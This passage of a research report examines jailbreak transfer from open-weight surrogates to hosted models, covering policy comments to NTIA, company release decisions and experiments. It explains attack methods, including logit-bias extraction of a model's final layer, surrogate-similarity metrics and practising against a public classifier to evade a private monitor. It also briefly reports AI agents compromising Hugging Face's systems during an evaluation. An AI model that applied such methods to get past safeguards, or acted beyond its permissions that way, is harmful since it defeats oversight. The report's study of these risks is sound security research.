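NTIA itself raised transfer in the background to its questions. It listed risks that people attribute to open-weight models, such as disinformation and fake intimate images, and included the argument that open models "enable development of attacks against proprietary models" because developers train both kinds on similar data. In a footnote, the agency quoted Zou and colleagues on how their attack texts had worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

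None of the numbered questions mentions such attacks, but companies could have discussed them in answering several. NTIA asked what risks come with widely available weights, and whether governments or other groups could use the weights in novel ways to "create or exacerbate security risks". It also asked which tests would help determine the risks of publishing a model and what other issues it should consider, and it welcomed input on relevant questions it hadn't thought of. The agency had described the risk of transfer and cited the paper, so a company that answered in detail without mentioning transfer had probably at least heard of the risk.

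The request may still have steered people away from transfer, because NTIA repeatedly asked how the risks of open models compare with those of closed ones. Someone answering that question will tend to judge which of the two is more dangerous. They can easily miss transfer, where the open model causes harm by making the closed one less safe.

NTIA was also asking mainly about "dual-use foundation models". Under the president's order, these are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A surrogate doesn't need to be large or good at such tasks. NTIA later treated the size requirement as a threshold of 10 billion parameters, and two of the four surrogates in the 2023 experiment had only 7 billion. The agency did say it was interested in models outside the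 definition, so commenters could still discuss them.

### Meta's use of the 2023 attack

Meta cites the attack paper by Zou and colleagues once in its 48-page comment, in answer to the question about how open and closed models compare. Meta writes that "a closed approach is not necessarily safer" and gives four examples: outsiders can steal weights, "API safeguards are fallible", companies can release models by accident, and insiders can be a threat. The footnote cites only the attack paper, which does not cover theft, accidents or insiders, so Meta presumably meant it to support the point about API safeguards.

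Spelled out, the argument around that sentence goes roughly like this:

1. Regulators should judge open models by marginal risk, compared with both existing technology and closed models.
2. Closed models aren't secure. Their weights can leak, and users can get past the safeguards on an API, as Zou and colleagues showed.
3. So keeping the weights private doesn't necessarily make a model safer.
4. Open models have security benefits of their own, mainly that many outsiders can look for flaws and report them.
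5. So open models are, in general, the safer option.

The third step is a modest claim that follows from the second. But the paper cited in the second step complicates the first. Zou and colleagues developed their attack on open-weight models descended from Meta's own LLaMA. If attackers would have found GPT-3.5 harder to break without such models, some of the weakness that Meta attributes to closed models results from publishing weights.

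In an invented example, a hosted model answers 20% of forbidden requests from attackers who have no open-weight surrogate and 50% from attackers who have one. A regulator analyzing marginal risk would attribute 30 of those 50 percentage points to the open-weight models. If the regulator looked only at the hosted model's 50% failure rate, keeping weights private would seem to achieve little.

Meta could have made its point without this paper, however. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties non-profit, collected several studies of jailbreaks that don't require access to model weights. CDT (2024) cites one in which handwritten prompts got past the defences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 75% of the time. In another, researchers translated forbidden requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and GPT-4 answered 79% of them. The highest success rate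 against GPT-4 in the 2023 transfer experiment was 46.9%. The studies used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but the safeguards of the time were clearly failing against attacks that didn't use open weights.

The objection therefore doesn't refute Meta's claim that closed models aren't necessarily safer. Meta's broader claim that open models are generally safer is harder to defend, because Meta recommends analyzing marginal risk but never considers whether publishing weights makes other companies' hosted models easier to attack. The paper it cites in a footnote gives a reason to consider this.

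### Jailbreaks in the rest of Meta's comment

Meta mentions jailbreaks elsewhere in the comment, mostly to make the same point. On privacy, it acknowledges that developers of closed models can screen prompts for attempts to extract personal information, but says nobody has yet made such screening resilient to jailbreaks. In a footnote about people removing the guardrails of open models, it cites two press articles that, judging by their titles, are about jailbreaking GPT models.

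Meta comes closer to treating transfer as a benefit when it discusses security research. It cites *ArtPrompt*, a 2024 paper on jailbreaks that use pictures made of text characters, as an example of research on closed and open models that "identified vulnerabilities and will help developers identify appropriate solutions". It also says that open research benefits the whole field, including companies that keep their models closed. Meta doesn't go on to argue that open weights let researchers find the weaknesses of hosted models before criminals do. Its most concrete example concerns its own chatbots. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant.

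Two passages suggest why transfer had no obvious place in Meta's thinking. Meta divides responsibility for AI among the company that provides a model, the developers who adapt it, the businesses that deploy it and the people who use it. A company whose hosted model is attacked with the help of a Llama model fits none of these roles, since it may never have used Llama. Meta also admits that it can't patch an open model after release, but points out that attackers who find a flaw in a hosted model are unlikely to report it, so its owner has to detect and fix it. With transfer, the owner would have to fix a flaw that attackers had found by practising on somebody else's model.

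When NTIA asked about novel security risks, Meta said that malicious groups will use both open weights and closed models available through APIs. It did not discuss using one kind of model to attack the other. When NTIA asked what other issues it should consider, Meta referred the agency to its first answer, which was about defining openness.

The comment shows that Meta knew of the attack and thought it was useful evidence in favor of open weights. But Meta never mentions that the attack started on open models, so the comment doesn't count as an example of Meta treating transfer as a reason for release.

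### OpenAI's two considerations

OpenAI's comment doesn't mention transfer, although the company had more reason than Meta to complain about it. Its hosted models were among the targets of transferred jailbreaks in 2023, and Zou and colleagues had shared their results with the company before publishing.

OpenAI describes two considerations specific to open-weight releases, both about what people could do with the open model itself. First, malicious users can modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it, so developers should test modified versions. Second, developers may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards, the filters and monitoring that a company runs around a hosted model, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

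OpenAI later used this comment in the gpt-oss model card, which makes it better evidence about a release than most filings. OpenAI named much the same risks in 2024 as it examined in 2025, so the absence of jailbreak transfer from the gpt-oss documents seems less likely to be an oversight in one model card. Transfer may not have been part of how the company thought about open weights.

Transfer would have complicated another argument in the comment. OpenAI says that it and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. With transfer, an attacker can develop a jailbreak offline on a surrogate model, where OpenAI can't see the work, but the final attempt still has to pass through OpenAI's servers. Hosting would therefore keep most of the advantage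 that OpenAI claimed for it.

OpenAI's recommendations would have done little about jailbreak transfer. The company proposed that developers assess catastrophic risks only for highly capable models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop. It said that for cheaper models, the danger was low and such assessments could use up much of the budget and discourage innovation. This exemption is reasonable for dangers that come from a model's own capabilities, but it would also cover cheap models that are good surrogates for attacking closed ones, as Vicuna was.

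OpenAI wrote that if a future model posed severe risks, strengthening the "external environment" first might make an open release safer. A developer could warn infrastructure providers or limit the model to an API for a while, much as security researchers delay publishing a flaw until others have had time to fix it. OpenAI's examples are early access for critical infrastructure providers, better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and better detection of disease outbreaks. It doesn't mention other AI companies, but the suggestion would extend quite easily to transfer. Developers would let those companies use the new weights to attack their own hosted models before everyone else gets them.

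### Google, Microsoft and the other companies

Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) describes the company as "one of only a handful" to have released both leading closed models and open-weight ones, so Google could have addressed jailbreak transfer from both perspectives. The Decoder reports that Google described openness as a spectrum on which the risk depends on the form of release. That position could cover jailbreak transfer, but it isn't evidence that Google raised the issue, and Google's full comment needs a separate check before a finding is recorded.

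Open Source Initiative summarises the filings of Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face in a few sentences each. Microsoft asked for policies that foster innovation and for adjustments "to address risks of concern", IBM argued that open development increases safety, and Hugging Face wanted standards for safety by design. None of the summaries mentions attacks on hosted models, but they are too short to tell us much about whether the full filings do, so those need to be checked too.

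The Open Source Initiative, which has a position in the debate, chose which comments to summarise. Its list omits Anthropic and Mistral, but it also omits OpenAI, which did file a comment, so the list can't show whether Anthropic or Mistral filed one.

The summaries are more useful for showing how companies wanted the government to assign responsibility. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, recommended placing obligations on whoever deploys a model and allowing open weights even for the most capable systems. Under that rule, if a transferred jailbreak worked on a company's chatbot, the company would be responsible rather than the publisher of the surrogate model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". A company with a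 hosted model would have invited that accusation by complaining about transfer. This may have discouraged some companies from raising it, though none has said so.

### Civil-society comments

Outside the industry, CDT also pointed to jailbreaks of closed models when it opposed broad restrictions on open ones, arguing that closed models' guardrails are fragile too. Its main evidence was a study in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted one, on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely undermined the safeguards of both. CDT concluded that weak guardrails may not be a key difference between the two kinds of model. It cited Zou and colleagues in a footnote as further research with similar results.

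The objection to Meta's citation also applies here, because the attack didn't succeed against open and closed models independently. But CDT relies on the attack much less than Meta does. The fine-tuning study and most of the other work CDT cites did not use one company's model to attack another's.

The risk that one company's model will weaken another's safeguards doesn't come only from open-weight releases. CDT mentions researchers who used GPT-4 to automate the search for jailbreaks, which then worked on Claude 2, Vicuna and GPT-4 itself. This complicates the case against open weights, but an attacker who uses GPT-4 this way has to send the whole search through OpenAI's servers, where the company could notice and stop it.

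CDT says access to weights helps auditors test for jailbreaks more effectively than they could by trial and error. That passage doesn't discuss attackers, who gain the same advantage from a surrogate model.

Among the comments, the one from Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, came closest to describing transfer as a risk. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) questioned whether AI models gain as much security from openness as ordinary software does. Open code lets more people find and repair mistakes in ordinary software, but a language model's weights are unreadable, and even a well-understood weakness is hard to fix. He noted that access to the weights of downloadable models "appears to enable the discovery of particularly strong adversarial attacks", and that customers would want to know how well a model, "whether downloadable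 or otherwise", resists them.

With those last words, Withers extends the worry to hosted models, but he doesn't quite say that an attack found on a downloadable model will work on a hosted one. He offers this as an example of a claim that people should test, and doesn't use it to argue for restricting any release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans, argued that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm. Its reasons included that safety training is easy to remove, that use of the model isn't monitored and that a release can't be undone. It also said that attackers may find jailbreaks of hosted models more easily than developers can prevent them. MIRI had the most to gain from arguing that open weights make this worse through jailbreak transfer,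 but it didn't mention the idea.

MIRI's proposed test for misuse would also miss jailbreak transfer. Evaluators would improve the model in every feasible way, then try to get its help with dangerous tasks such as developing biological weapons. If they failed despite drawing out its full abilities, the developer could consider the weights safe to release as far as misuse is concerned. Like the biology tests Meta later ran on Glimmer, this test measures only what the open model itself can do.

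The omission probably reflects MIRI's priorities. MIRI said that its answers would mainly concern powerful future systems that escape human control, and that current models probably don't pose such a risk. It therefore had less reason to devote ten pages to the jailbreaks of 2023.

### What NTIA made of the comments

NTIA's July 2024 report recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. Its *Public Safety* section brings up transfer again, stating that people who experiment on open weights can also find ways to attack hosted models, since open models are easier to tamper with and may resemble closed ones.

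NTIA cites the 2023 paper on levels of access, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, rather than a public comment, for its example of a jailbreak that researchers discovered on Meta's Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. If the example refers to the 2023 experiment, it is slightly inaccurate, because the surrogate models in that experiment were derived from the original LLaMA, not Llama 2. Elsewhere in the same section, NTIA cites filings by CDT and two other organisations. The agency may have preferred a published paper here, or few commenters may have written about transfer.

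NTIA mentioned transfer but did little with it. The section examines two risks in detail, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. For weapons, NTIA says that researchers still need to work out how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models compares with that of modifying open ones. This treats the two as alternative routes for an attacker, although someone could use an open model to find a jailbreak that works on a closed one. In the part on cyberattacks, NTIA says that attackers can use open models to exploit weaknesses in other AI models, naming data poisoning, prompt injection and data extraction as the methods, but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

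### Who raised transfer, and why

Governments consulted on related questions in 2025, when the US gathered views for its AI Action Plan and the EU drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Those filings, and any from consultations in 2026, need a separate check. They could differ from the 2024 comments because companies' interests have changed. Meta, for example, had no leading closed language model in 2024 but has sold one since 2026, so a recent Meta filing that still cited jailbreaks of hosted models in favour of open weights would be stronger evidence than one from 2024.

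In the table, "unchecked" has the same meaning as in the earlier table of models.

| Source | How attacks on hosted models come up | Purpose | Transfer as a risk of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's request, February 2024 | Attackers may use open models to develop attacks on proprietary ones | To list possible risks for comment | Raised |
| Meta | Cites Zou and colleagues once, and mentions jailbreaks elsewhere | To argue that closed models aren't necessarily safer | None found |
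| OpenAI | Describes misuse of its hosted models, but no jailbreaks | To explain the advantages of hosting | None found |
| CDT | Cites Zou and colleagues among studies of weak guardrails | To argue that closed models share the problem | Unchecked |
| Withers (CNAS) | Says that access to weights seems to help people find strong attacks | To ask for evidence about the risks and benefits of openness | Implied, but not stated |
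| MIRI | Says that jailbreaks may be easier to find than to prevent | To show that monitoring has limits | None found |
| Google, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Anthropic, Mistral | Unchecked, including whether they filed | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NTIA's report, July 2024 | Experiments on open weights can reveal ways to exploit proprietary models | To describe a risk, with no recommendation specific to it | Raised |
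| AI Action Plan, EU code of practice, 2026 consultations | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

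## Whether transfer changed how closed models were released

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have responded to transferred jailbreaks by delaying a hosted model's release until it resisted attacks developed on open-weight models, limiting who could use it, or changing what its API reveals. They first had reason to do any of this after the July 2023 attack.

### What the companies said in 2023

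Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack in the same week that they published, so the companies had only a few days to react. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy, told him that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that its chatbot, Bard, already had guardrails like those the researchers had in mind, and that Google would keep improving them.

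A Google spokesperson told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that the company was continuing to tune its Bard Safety Classifier to detect prompt injection and had a red team looking for new prompts that get around the rules.

None of these statements announces a delay, restriction or withdrawal. Each describes work that the company said was already under way, so they don't show that the attack changed anyone's priorities. They are also weak evidence of what the companies did later, because a press office can't settle release policy in a few days. The attacked models were already in service, so their release could no longer be delayed. A response would more likely appear in the launch documents for each company's next models, which need a separate check.

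The companies could at least have blocked the published attack texts, although Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that anyone could quickly produce more. No company confirms in the quoted statements that it blocked the published texts, though it could easily have done so without telling anyone.

Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin professor who also worked as a researcher at Google, was more alarmed than Google's spokesman. He called the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails, and thought more discoveries like it might lead to legislation. His personal opinion isn't evidence that Google changed its plans.

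The companies also didn't blame open weights, although other people did. Metz's article, which carried the companies' statements, discussed Meta's decision to share its technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* called the attack "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model". The center's researchers had helped develop the attack, but the newsletter wrongly implies that they started from Llama 2.

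### An attack that did change a product

In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that anyone with ordinary API access could recover part of a hosted model's weights. The paper had a documented effect on two companies' products.

The attack exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. To choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), the model first produces an internal list of h numbers, g. It multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

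probabilities = softmax(W · g)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 8,192, so its lists of 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h lists, from different random prompts, will find that every further list is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of independent lists is h. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, up to an unknown linear transformation.

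Hosted models didn't hand over all their logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let users add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that had been the likeliest to begin with. If y is the log probability that the API reports and z is the underlying logit, then for each boosted token i:

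z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

(The paper prints B with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives each logit relative to R, which is enough for the attack.

Extracting the final layer of two older OpenAI models cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, and OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would have cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

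Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs "in response to our attack", to make it harder to carry out. The companies' statements in 2023 did not make that causal link. The researchers were well placed to know, since several worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed the results. Still, this is the researchers' account, not an announcement by either company.

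It is less clear what each company changed. The paper's main text describes the changes as similar to the defences it proposes, but doesn't link a particular defence to either company. The simplest defence is to remove logit bias altogether, which would inconvenience customers who use it to steer a model's output. Another is to refuse any request that combines logit bias with log probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. The paper also notes that access to logit bias had already begun to change as providers added defences. The details could be checked against the companies' API change notes from early 2024.

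This was extraction rather than transfer, because the attacker sends every query to the target model and needs no surrogate. The attacker recovers part of that model's weights instead of an answer to a forbidden request. The two could be connected if the stolen layer made other attacks on the same model easier, a possibility that Carlini and colleagues mention but leave to future work.

The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google took transfer less seriously. They could hinder extraction by restricting one or two API settings, and the researchers worked with them to put protections in place before publishing. Neither was true of the 2023 attack. A transferred jailbreak is just text, so a company can't block it by disabling text input without disabling the chatbot.

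### Hidden probabilities and hidden reasoning

The documented reason for restricting token probabilities is therefore extraction. Restricting them may also hinder someone who searches for jailbreaks directly on a hosted model, because the probabilities could show whether a failed attempt came close. But it does nothing against transfer, because an attacker can read every probability on a surrogate, and it makes surrogates more useful by comparison.

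Companies also withhold the design of their models. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI left the size, architecture and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report. They say people often attribute this secrecy to competition and to safety, since knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. That safety reason does not apply to transferred attacks, which work without details of the target model.

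Newer models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies may not show it to users in full. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its own testers could read the chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which is available to outsiders, and that this access made jailbreaks easier to find. This implies that hiding them protects the model, but OpenAI mentions the access to show how demanding its tests were, not to explain why it hides anything. Developers' original explanations for hiding reasoning need a separate check.

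An open-weight reasoning model may give attackers some of that advantage back. Anyone running one can read its full reasoning about whether to refuse and revise the attack accordingly. How much this would help against a hosted model depends on how similarly the two reason, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for its hosted reasoning models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

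On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The company attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. With little human guidance, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction.

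Jailbreaks matter to this decision even though Anthropic doesn't give them as the reason. A company could release even a model with very strong hacking skills if it were sure the model would refuse every malicious request. Anthropic writes that it is still developing the safeguards for the next models it will release generally, which suggests that it didn't trust its existing safeguards for a model this capable. It monitors the Mythos partners with classifiers that look for misuse but don't block anything. When it generally releases models with strong hacking skills, it plans to block clearly prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, riskier work that has some legitimate purposes.

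Attacks developed on open-weight models could have contributed to that distrust, but Anthropic doesn't mention them in its account of the release decision or in the chapter on cybersecurity. The card's appendix includes tests of robustness against adaptive attackers, so it needs a separate check before "none found" is recorded for the whole document.

Anthropic has since produced more models in this class. On its page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks". The system card shared by Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 also needs checking.

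### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra, four months after Anthropic's decision. On August 7, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That is defensible only if slowing development is different from restricting access, which Anthropic had done in April.

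On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against "cyber misuse and unauthorized model actions". The concern about unauthorized actions came partly from an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a hacking evaluation, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It released Astra on September 3, at first limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

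Jailbreaks are relevant to protection against misuse, but not to unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI lists better resistance to jailbreaks among the improvements it made for Astra, reporting that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), lists jailbreak resistance second among seven points, after the cyber level.

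OpenAI thus delayed a hosted model partly to protect it against misuse, including by making it harder to jailbreak. Of the release decisions examined so far, this one comes closest to being shaped by transfer. But OpenAI doesn't say where it expects jailbreaks to come from, and neither document mentions attacks developed on open-weight models. OpenAI may also have planned the extra training before it knew how capable Astra was at hacking.

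OpenAI has also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of its results in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. If so, the concern was the model's own behavior, which would be a problem even without jailbreaks. OpenAI's full explanation still needs to be checked.

### What OpenAI tested Astra against

The Astra card contains a transfer test, although OpenAI doesn't call it one. The company used attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, then tried them on Astra. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that each model refused.

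| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

The older models do badly partly because, as OpenAI points out, the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. Between about 2% and 9% of the attacks carried over to Astra, with the highest rate in cybersecurity, the area that had caused the delay. These figures are for the model without the filters that surround it in OpenAI's products.

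This shows that OpenAI cares whether old jailbreaks work on new models. It is much weaker evidence about open-weight surrogates, because the prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's own hosted models. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist this kind of attacker. To check for over-fitting, it had an attacker held out of training write half the prompts in each set, but that attacker also targeted GPT models. Attacks developed on an unrelated open-weight model could transfer less well because the models differ, or better because Astra had never trained against anything like them.

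A second, similarly structured test covered prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions against Astra. The competitions were held in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so contestants had presumably developed the attacks on other models. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan estimated that the attacks would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of the test, OpenAI doesn't say which models the contestants attacked or whether any had open weights.

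OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), counting only the computing done by the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private companies also tested the model and were told which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

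Testers who can read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies will probably find more persuasive prompts in ordinary language than an outsider practising on a different model would. This could make a separate transfer test unnecessary for those prompts. It is less clear that the testers would find more of the odd-looking strings that an automatic search can produce, like those of 2023. In its sections on jailbreaks and red-teaming, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone ran such a search on Astra's own weights or tried strings found on gpt-oss.

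The card's threat model covers transfer but doesn't mention it by name. OpenAI lists reusable jailbreaks among the cyber threats it prepares for, and a universal jailbreak developed on an open-weight model would count as one. For biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. By that reasoning, a transferred jailbreak is a serious problem only if it keeps working throughout a long project while OpenAI monitors the account.

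OpenAI's own open-weight releases might help attackers get past one of those monitors. For higher-risk uses, some of Astra's filters read the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. OpenAI trains these filters separately for each model, and an outsider can't practise against them without Astra's weights. Another layer is a reasoning model that decides whether an answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI describes it as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a classifier whose weights the company has published. An attacker could use the public classifier as a surrogate for the private one, much as someone could practise on Mistral's Shieldstral. The attacker would still lack OpenAI's internal policies, and the two classifiers may have been trained very differently. In the safeguards section, OpenAI doesn't discuss whether publishing gpt-oss-safeguard makes the private classifier easier to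 get past.

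## Why release documents leave transfer out

None of the release documents checked so far gives jailbreak transfer as a reason for withholding, delaying or changing a model. In the shorter documents, the omission may not mean much, but OpenAI's gpt-oss card and Meta's card for Muse Glimmer discuss misuse in enough detail that it needs an explanation. Neither card gives one, so outsiders have to check the likely reasons against the evidence.

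Developers might believe that attackers already have all the surrogate models they need, or that attacks developed on open-weight models seldom work on current hosted models. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide direct evidence on both beliefs. Developers might also think that transfer is someone else's responsibility, that fine-tuning is a bigger problem, or that the subject is best kept private. The evidence for these views is more circumstantial.

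### Attackers may already have enough surrogates

A developer could argue that attackers can already practise jailbreaks on many open-weight models that work well enough, and that a new one would work no better. Surrogate uplift would then be close to zero, and the developer would have nothing to report.

*JailBound* (2026) supports the claim that existing surrogates work. It tested attacks developed on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B against other companies' models, without adapting them to each target. The attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% against GPT-4.1 and 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen2.5-14B is small, and researchers were already using it by mid-2025, so an attacker didn't need this year's releases to reach these success rates.

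The claim that a new surrogate would work no better is weaker, because it treats all surrogates as interchangeable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, collected ten responses per prompt, and had another model score how helpful and harmful the responses were.

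They also measured how alike the models were. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly inside its network. This gives a set of links between prompts, G, for each model. The similarity of models A and B is the number of links they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

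Whenever two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs shared jailbreaks too, so similarity helps transfer but isn't essential.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the model it imitated after this training than before. Zou and colleagues proposed a similar test in 2023, when they suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT responses had made it a good surrogate. The main difference is that the targets here were open-weight models, without the extra protection around a hosted product.

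Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, developed jailbreaks on several open-weight models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. A fine-tuned model was significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks developed on the model it was built from than to those developed on unrelated models. This matters to any company that builds a private product on a public model. It may also matter to Meta, if Meta made its newer hosted Muse Spark by further training the version that is now public.

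Models from the same company also seem to share weaknesses. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. It paired hosted models with open-weight ones expected to behave similarly, such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max with Qwen2-VL-7B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with Gemma 3. Attacks transferred better within these pairs than within randomly chosen ones.

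*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers of an earlier public competition reran 4,700 successful prompt injection attacks on 19 models. Models from the same provider, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Most of the models were hosted, so the result doesn't directly test whether a company's open-weight and hosted models share weaknesses.

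How firmly the surrogate refuses also seems to matter. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 nonsense strings on each of four small open-weight models and studied which of them transferred. They relied on an earlier finding that a model's internal activity shifts in a consistent direction, v, when it meets a harmful request. Adding v to the activity makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. If a is the activity for a harmful request alone and a′ the activity with the string attached, the string's "push" is:

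push = a · v − a′ · v

Strings that moved the model further from refusing were more likely to transfer. Strings developed on Llama 3.2, which refuses more reliably than Qwen, also worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2. An open-weight model with good safety training could therefore be a better surrogate than the many weak ones already available.

Based on these studies, a developer could also reply that publishing a relative of its hosted model gives attackers less of an advantage if they can make a rough copy themselves. Angell and colleagues increased transfer without asking the target any harmful questions, so an attacker could in principle turn any open-weight model into such a copy. But they also found that training a model to imitate another from its own family barely changed how similar the two were, which they attribute partly to shared training data. None of these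 studies compared a homemade copy with an official relative, so it's unclear how much of the relative's advantage an attacker could reproduce.

The argument that attackers have enough surrogates is fairly good for a release that is not closely related to any hosted model. It is weak for Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, and doubtful for gpt-oss and Gemma.

### Transfer may be too weak to matter

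A developer might instead argue that attacks developed on any open-weight model rarely get past today's hosted models, and that classifiers stop most of those that do. Several experiments support the first claim.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides the strongest support. It reports the results of rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. On these figures, someone who wants a widely transferable attack would do better to develop it on a well-defended hosted model than on a weak open-weight one.

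The organisers say the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could notice what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The result also may not apply to jailbreaks, because the competition tested prompt injection, and a model that ignores planted instructions might still answer a forbidden request from its user.

Earlier methods also did badly against newer targets. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models don't transfer reliably to proprietary ones. It argues that this happens because a jailbreak draws the original model's attention away from the harmful words in a request, while a different model still attends to them.

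*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a search for a single added text that works on many requests, much like the 2023 search. The text found on Vicuna-7B worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models remained low. Vicuna's link to GPT-3.5 may explain the difference. The result is weaker evidence about current models because all four targets are old.

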